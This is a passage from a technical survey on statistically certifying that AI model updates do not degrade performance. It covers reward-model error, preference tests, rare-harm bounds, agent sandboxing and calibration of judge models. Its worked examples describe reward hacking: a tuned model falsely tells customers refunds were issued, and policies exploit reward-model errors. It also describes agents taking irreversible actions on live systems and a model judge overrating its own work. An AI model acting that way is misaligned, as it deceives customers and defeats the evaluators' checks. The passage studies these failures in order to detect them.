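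PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so false acceptances can add up over a run. Its theorem also doesn't cover the reuse of PACE's 40 problems. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) handles reuse more cleanly. Each test runs the update and the current version on new cases, and any stored benchmark is fixed before the updates it will be used to test are known.

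#### How strict the error limit should be

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found that limiting the chance of *any* false acceptance can stop progress altogether. They let agents revise their own prompts, memory and workflow for 30 rounds, with 200 validation examples. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' test accepted only three updates in 60 runs, mostly because of the sample size. Dividing a 5% error budget equally over 30 rounds gives a Hoeffding margin of 25 percentage points with 200 paired examples.

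Their own method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful. It also requires more evidence when examples have appeared in earlier rounds. On average, 2.8% of the updates it accepted brought no improvement, compared with 45.6% under the usual rule of keeping any update that scores higher. The final gains were much closer, at 24.8 percentage points for TRUST and 23.6 for the usual rule, so bad updates did less lasting damage than one might expect from their number.

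The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings in the main experiment, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lose ten points or more. It also depends on the user choosing a large enough correction for reused examples, and Gao and colleagues give no way to find the exact value from data.

#### Saving labels

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) instead reduces the number of fresh labels needed. When two classifiers give the same answer, the true label can't affect the comparison, so a sequential test needs labels only where they disagree. If their disagreement rate is below the tolerated loss, the test needs no labels. Across updates that included fine-tuned language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything. The method suits the retailer if the model sorts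 complaints into categories. It doesn't help with free text, because two replies almost always differ and a judge has to score both. Balachandran also excludes judged and preference-based scores from the guarantee.

### Rare harms

If the true rate of a harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence therefore takes about three million replies without the harm. Using Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 trillion, so an exact binomial bound is much better here.

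Even a much safer model can fail. If its true rate of harmful replies is one in ten million, a sample of three million has a 26% chance of containing at least one. The scoring also has to be nearly perfect. An automatic check with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 3,000 harmless replies in that sample, and people would have to review them all. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee of improvement doesn't bound catastrophic losses, and neither does any other test of an average.

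*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, samples from that version, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original model would produce harmful responses. For a given prompt, this can estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful response. Importance weights help here because the researchers choose a sampling model that produces the harm often. If the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original model does produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

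*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt in a set is to elicit a behaviour, then forecasts the highest probabilities in a much larger set. The forecast can warn a company about risks that its test is too small to reveal. A certificate would also require the assumption that the pattern in the tail continues beyond the data.

### Agents that act on real systems

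Scoring a new reply does no harm if nobody sends it, but an *agent*, a model that can issue refunds or delete files, acts during the test. Running 5,600 test tasks on the live system would mean 5,600 sets of real actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, requires a copy of the site, simulated back-ends or a dry-run mode for both training and evaluation. Otherwise, an agent exploring a live system could repeat an irreversible action thousands of times.

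The sample sizes above also apply in such a sandbox, but the certificate covers only behaviour in the sandbox. If the simulation could misestimate the difference between two agents by three percentage points, a measured gain of three points does not prove any improvement with real customers.

Where no good sandbox exists, evaluators are back to needing offline tests, which have the same problems as before. One shortcut is to show the new agent each situation in the old agent's logs and score its choice. According to *The Replay Gap* (2026), this scores the wrong trajectories. Suppose the old agent asked a customer for a photograph of a damaged parcel, while the new one would have sent a refund. The rest of the log describes a conversation that the new agent would never have had. Importance weights don't solve this, because the old agent gives almost no probability to most of the text actions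 that the new one would take. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* instead simulates the consequences of the new agent's actions, so its accuracy depends on the simulator.

A small live trial may then be the best source of evidence. The retailer could assign a random 2% of its tasks to the new agent. With 10,000 tasks a day, it would take about a week to collect the roughly 1,400 tasks the new agent needs for an 80% chance of showing an improvement from 0.70 to 0.73. Pairing isn't possible, since two agents can't both resolve the same complaint. If a person approves each refund during the trial, the certificate covers the agent together with that person.

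As in the earlier mixing example, a 2% share can't lower average success by more than two percentage points. But that calculation treats every failure as one unsettled complaint, so it doesn't limit the damage if the agent can delete the order database.

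## What a certificate means when the reward is learned from preferences

The scores in a fresh-response test often come from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's comparisons of replies to predict which ones they would like. The test's δ then covers chance variation in the prompts and replies, but not mistakes in the reward model.

### A valid test of the wrong reward

Let r be the true average reward of a reply, r̂ the learned reward and e = r − r̂ the reward model's error. Then

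$$J(\pi_c)-J(\pi_b)=\big(\mathbb{E}_c[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_b[\hat r]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_c[e]-\mathbb{E}_b[e]\big).$$

The true gain is the gain in learned reward plus the change in average error. A test on learned scores bounds only the gain in learned reward. More prompts tighten that bound but don't affect the change in error.

Suppose the retailer's old model writes "your refund has been issued" in 10% of its replies, always truthfully, and those replies settle 88% of complaints. Its other replies settle 68%, which gives the usual 70% overall. A reward model trained on these logs learns both figures, so its predictions for the old model are exactly right on average. The engineers then train a new model to maximise the learned reward, and it announces a refund in 50% of its replies, including an extra 40% in which nobody has issued one.

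| Type of message | Share | Old model, true success | Tuned model, predicted | Tuned model, true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund really issued | 10% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Tuned model falsely announces a refund | 40% | 68% | 88% | 40% |
| Both models give an ordinary reply | 50% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| All messages | 100% | 70% | 78% | 58.8% |

With 1,000 messages, a paired t-test at δ = 0.05 would typically certify, correctly, that the learned reward has risen by at least 7.5 points, even though the true success rate has fallen by 11.2 points. With 100,000 messages, the certified gain in learned reward would be almost 8 points.

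Training against a reward model makes this kind of failure more likely, because it searches for responses with high predicted scores. According to *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, a post on LessWrong, a reward model can be accurate on its training data and still be badly wrong about responses that were very rare in that data, and the new policy may learn to exploit those errors. The certificate in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* has the same weakness, since it bounds a cost that a network learned from comparisons.

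The distance between the policies limits how much the average error can change. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_c[e]-\mathbb{E}_b[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_b[e^2]},$$

where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the models' responses. Suppose the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the old model's replies is 5 percentage points. For best-of-4 sampling, the predicted gain could then be wrong by up to 5.7 points, and for best-of-16 by up to 13.5. For the 55/45 model with 1,000-token replies the limit is about 720 points, which is useless. Fresh responses remove the importance weights from the test's sampling error, but the same divergence still determines how far we can trust a reward model trained on old replies.

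### What comparisons can identify

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, preference comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in the reward for each prompt. These constants cancel in the expected difference between two models, but in a finite sample they cancel exactly only if both models answer the same prompts. Suppose the reward model adds 5 to every reply to a Polish message. If 6% of the candidate's test messages are in Polish and 5% of the baseline's are, the candidate's average reward gains 0.05 relative to the baseline's for a reason unrelated to the quality of its replies.

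The formula also sets the scale of the reward by how consistently judges agree, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. If 99% of judges prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, the reward gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. If only 60% prefer a reply with the correct account number to one with a wrong number, the gap is about 0.4. The spelling mistake therefore lowers the reward about 11 times as much as the wrong account number does.

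Unanimous comparisons also can't show how bad a very bad reply is. If all 100 judges prefer the baseline's reply to the candidate's, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the reward gap is at least 3.5, but it could be 10 or 1,000. A lower bound on the candidate's average gain requires a limit on how bad its worst replies can be, so the user has to assume one.

### Win rate against mean reward

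A test can avoid the reward model by having people compare the two models' replies directly. It then certifies a win rate, and the model with the higher win rate can have the lower mean reward.

Suppose the reward for the candidate's reply is 1 higher than the baseline's on 60% of prompts and 2 lower on the other 40%. The mean reward then changes by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. A judge who always picks the reply with the higher reward gives the candidate a 60% win rate, and a test with about 150 prompts has an 80% chance of correctly certifying that the win rate is above half, even though the mean reward has fallen.

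Less consistent judges can change the result. If they follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer the candidate 73% of the time when it is better by 1 and 12% of the time when it is worse by 2. The candidate's win rate is then 48.6%, so the win rate and the mean agree in this case.

The win rate and the average reward can disagree even under Bradley-Terry. Suppose judges choose the candidate 70% of the time on five prompts out of six, and only 1% of the time on the sixth. The win rate is 58.5%. Inverting Bradley-Terry's logistic curve gives reward gaps of 0.85 and −4.6, for an average of −0.06. With a normal curve, another common choice, the gaps are 0.52 and −2.33, and the average is +0.05. The sign of the improvement depends on the assumed *link function*, which converts reward gaps into choice probabilities. Most methods for learning from preferences assume that the link is known. In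 *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying call this assumption restrictive because human preferences are complex, and they propose a method that works with an unknown link.

Win rates can also go round in circles. Suppose there are three equally common types of message, and three successive releases earn these rewards:

| Release | Delivery | Billing | Returns | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
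| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The second release beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each on two thirds of messages. The retailer could therefore cycle through the three releases forever, certifying an "improvement" at every step without raising the mean.

### POSTPI

Tse and colleagues aim for the stronger guarantee, that performance does not degrade under the unobserved true reward, using preference data alone. Their method is called POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement). They argue that conventional training on human feedback returns poor policies unacceptably often.

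The researchers support the guarantee with theory and report that POSTPI reliably provided it in experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks such as reaching a goal without hitting hazards. A simulator is useful here because experimenters can hide its reward from the algorithm and later use that reward to count wrong acceptances.

Any guarantee of this kind needs an assumption that connects preferences to reward. The two-world argument about logged data applies here too. If the comparisons would look the same under two rewards, and the candidate is better under one but worse under the other, a valid test can accept the candidate with probability at most δ in either case.

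One general way to use such an assumption is to build a set C of all the reward functions that the comparisons haven't ruled out. The test accepts the candidate only if it beats the baseline under every one:

$$\min_{r\in C}\big(J_r(\pi_c)-J_r(\pi_b)\big)>0.$$

If C contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most δ. (A test that estimates the expected rewards from samples has to reserve part of δ for that.)

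Suppose a reply earns *a* points for offering a refund and *b* points for being friendly. The comparisons show that *a* is between 0.8 and 1.2 and *b* is between −0.1 and 0.5.

- One candidate offers refunds in 10 percentage points more of its replies and is friendly in 20 points more. Its worst possible gain is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06, so it passes.
- Another offers refunds in 5 points fewer but is friendly in 40 points more. At the middle of both ranges it gains 0.03, but in the worst case it loses 0.10, so the answer is No Solution Found.

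Jia uses a related idea to train language models. The language model plays a game against a reward model constrained to a confidence set built from preferences, and the algorithm keeps collecting comparisons as the language model changes. Jia proves bounds on *regret*, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. These bounds are useful for training, but they don't limit the probability of accepting a particular candidate that is worse than the baseline.

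#### From simulated robots to text

A guarantee like POSTPI's would be easier to extend to language models in one respect. The candidate can write fresh responses, so the test can estimate the candidate's expected learned reward without importance weights.

The set of possible rewards, C, is a much bigger problem. A robot's reward may depend on a few measurements, such as its distance from the goal, while a reply's reward can depend on any detail of the text. If C contains every reward that a large network could represent, it will almost certainly include one under which the candidate is worse, so no candidate will pass. Limiting C to rewards given by a short formula keeps it small but may exclude the true reward. For example, the formula for refunds and friendliness has no term for whether an announced refund is real.

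The comparisons would also have to include the kinds of replies the candidate writes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does something similar during training. A person specifies an approximate reward, an algorithm trains a policy to maximise it, and people compare the policy's trajectories with those of a safe reference policy. The method uses these comparisons to correct the reward, then repeats the process. On benchmarks where policies tend to exploit errors in the reward, it reached good policies with substantially fewer comparisons than the alternatives. A certificate for the final policy would still need new comparisons, since the old ones helped to shape that policy.

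Language models have no simulator with a known true reward to count errors against. People also disagree about replies, so "the true reward" has to mean something like an average over a specified group of judges.

### Reusing logged rankings

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, made an early attempt to evaluate a new language model using rankings of another model's responses. In their setting, the old policy lists K of L possible responses, and a person ranks them by preference. A policy's value is the probability that the response it lists first is the person's favourite.

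They compare several estimators:

- The *direct method* fits a reward model to the rankings and predicts how often people would agree with the new policy's first choice.
- *Inverse propensity scoring* is ordinary importance weighting, applied to each logged list as a whole.
- *SetIPS* reweights the set of responses and ignores the order in which the old policy listed them.
- Doubly robust versions combine a reward model with either kind of weight.

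Ignoring the order helps because a person's favourite depends only on which responses are in the list. Suppose the possible responses are A, B and C, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% under the old policy and 20%, 30% and 50% under the new one. The list "A, C" has weight 0.625 and the list "C, A" has weight 1.6, but the set containing A and C is equally likely under both policies, so its weight is 1. If a person prefers C, SetIPS should count the probability that the new policy would have listed C first given that set, which is 0.615.

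The printed formula instead uses C's share of the two probabilities, 0.5/0.7 = 0.714. Under the paper's sampling rule, that share is generally correct only when the list contains every possible response. The claim that SetIPS is unbiased therefore fails for shorter lists, and a certificate would need to use the corrected probability.

In simulations with seven possible responses, the doubly robust version of SetIPS was the most accurate when the reward formula was correct. When Bhargava and colleagues added noise to the features in that formula, the direct method became less accurate than the weighted methods.

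The language-model experiment used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven responses from popular models to each prompt. Phi3 was the logging policy, and the policies evaluated were mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3. Each model's probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1 over the seven stored responses. SetIPS was the most accurate with lists of more than two responses, and ordinary reweighting was the least accurate throughout. With two responses the direct method worked well, but for most prompts either response was about equally likely to be preferred, so a constant guess of 50% would also have done well.

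In the experiment, Llama3 only chooses among seven fixed responses. If the models wrote their own text, the weight for a pair of independent replies would be the product of their two importance weights. For 1,000-token replies in the 55/45 example, the second moment of the pair's weight would be about 440 million, compared with 21,000 for a single reply.

The definition of value also fails for free text. If a model writes two long replies independently, each is equally likely to be preferred, so every model scores 50% regardless of quality. A test for non-degradation has to compare the new model's replies with the old model's.

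Later work has moved towards collecting new comparisons. In *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) start with a stored preference dataset that may be biased or come from a poor rater, then collect more comparisons to identify the best policy.

### Calibrating an automatic judge

Human labels are expensive, so companies often have a language model score the replies. In the benchmark described earlier, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated such a judge, GPT-4.1 nano, against a small number of trusted labels from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

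They fit a curve that converts the judge's score into a predicted trusted score. The curve never falls as the judge's score rises, and its average prediction matches the average trusted label. A more flexible version also takes account of reply length, because judges often prefer longer replies whatever their quality. The estimate is then

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f(S_i)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(Y_j-\hat f_{-j}(S_j)\big),$$

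where S is the judge's score, Y is the trusted label, n is the number of replies with a judge's score and m the number with a trusted label. The curve f̂₋ⱼ is fitted without the group of examples that contains example j, so a label can't help predict itself. If the calibrated average is 0.74 and trusted labels average 0.01 below their predictions, the estimate is 0.73.

Without calibration, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, even though the raw scores ordered about 91% of policy pairs correctly. A judge can therefore rank models well and still be useless for testing against a fixed threshold.

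Calibrated intervals that left out uncertainty in the calibration curve also failed, containing the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. With 1,000 prompts and trusted labels for 5% of them, uncertainty in the curve accounted for about 90% of the total variance. Landesberg and Narayan corrected this with a bootstrap that refits the curve on each resample, which raised coverage to about 95%. These figures exclude the deliberately unhelpful policy.

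#### When the success rate changes

Calibration can also hide part of a real difference between models. In a separate experiment on human preferences, 51% of the test outcomes were positive. Landesberg and Narayan's estimate was 14 points too low when they calibrated on data with 30% positive outcomes, and 14 points too high when they calibrated on data with 70%.

This happens because a mediocre judge's score leaves a lot of doubt about whether a response succeeded, so the calibration curve pulls its estimate toward the success rate in its training data. In this experiment, the estimates captured only about a quarter to a third of the difference in success rate between the calibration and test data. If the retailer's judge behaved the same way, a candidate whose success rate had fallen from 70% to 60% would appear to have fallen to only about 67%, and a test with a five-point tolerance could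 accept it.

An older correction, which estimates the judge's false positive and false negative rates, had almost none of this bias. But its intervals were about nine times as wide when the calibration and test data matched, and it also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

### Auditing the judge on every candidate

A calibration curve fitted to the old model's replies can fail on the new model's replies, even on the same prompts, because the new model may write in a style that the judge overrates. Landesberg and Narayan therefore take a small sample of each candidate model's replies, get trusted labels for them, and test whether the average error is zero.

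Three of their four candidates passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average error of −0.31, meaning the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their procedure therefore reports no absolute score for that policy.

The exact scores are less clear. Landesberg and Narayan give 0.48 as the unhelpful policy's corrected score and say that the error did not change its rank. But adding 0.31 back gives an uncorrected score of 0.79, which would have ranked it first, above the ordinary policies' 0.75. The 0.48 may be the score before correction, which would make the true score about 0.17, but the audit detects the failure in either case.

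In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged its own solutions to programming problems and overrated them by 0.065 on average. The paper advises never using a model as its own judge without an audit.

In the false-refund example, the reward model's average error is zero on the old model's replies and −0.19 on the tuned model's. Labeling more of the old replies would never reveal this error, but labeling 100 of the tuned model's replies probably would, since −0.19 is nearly four standard errors from zero with that many labels.

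#### What the audit costs

Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing each candidate with 50 to 200 trusted labels. For five policies and 5,000 prompts, scoring replies with the judge and buying trusted labels for 5% of one policy's replies costs about a fourteenth as much as buying a trusted label for every reply. Auditing the other four policies raises that to about a twelfth with 50 labels each, or just over a tenth with 200.

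An audit of that size detects large errors, but passing it doesn't prove that the error is small. Suppose the judge explains half of the variance in the retailer's 0-or-1 outcomes. With 200 labels, the 95% margin on the average error is about 4.5 percentage points, more than the three-point gain the retailer wants to certify. Errors can also cancel in the average, as when the judge overrates replies in Polish and underrates those in English. For users who need more detail, Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the error separately in ten bands.

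For a certificate, including the new labels in the estimate is better than using them as a pass-or-fail check. The retailer can have the judge score both models' replies to many messages and get trusted labels for both replies on a random subset. The correction term in the formula removes the judge's average error for each model, and the confidence bound includes the remaining uncertainty. The earlier paired test needed about 890 labelled messages to detect an improvement from 0.70 to 0.73. If the judge explains half of the variance in the difference between the two models' outcomes, about 450 are enough, as long as judge scores are plentiful. A poor judge saves fewer labels but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

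The certificate is still only as reliable as the trusted labels. If GPT-5 shared the cheaper judge's bias toward confident announcements, for example, the audit would not detect it. The retailer's human raters may also prefer the false announcement unless they can look up whether a refund was issued.
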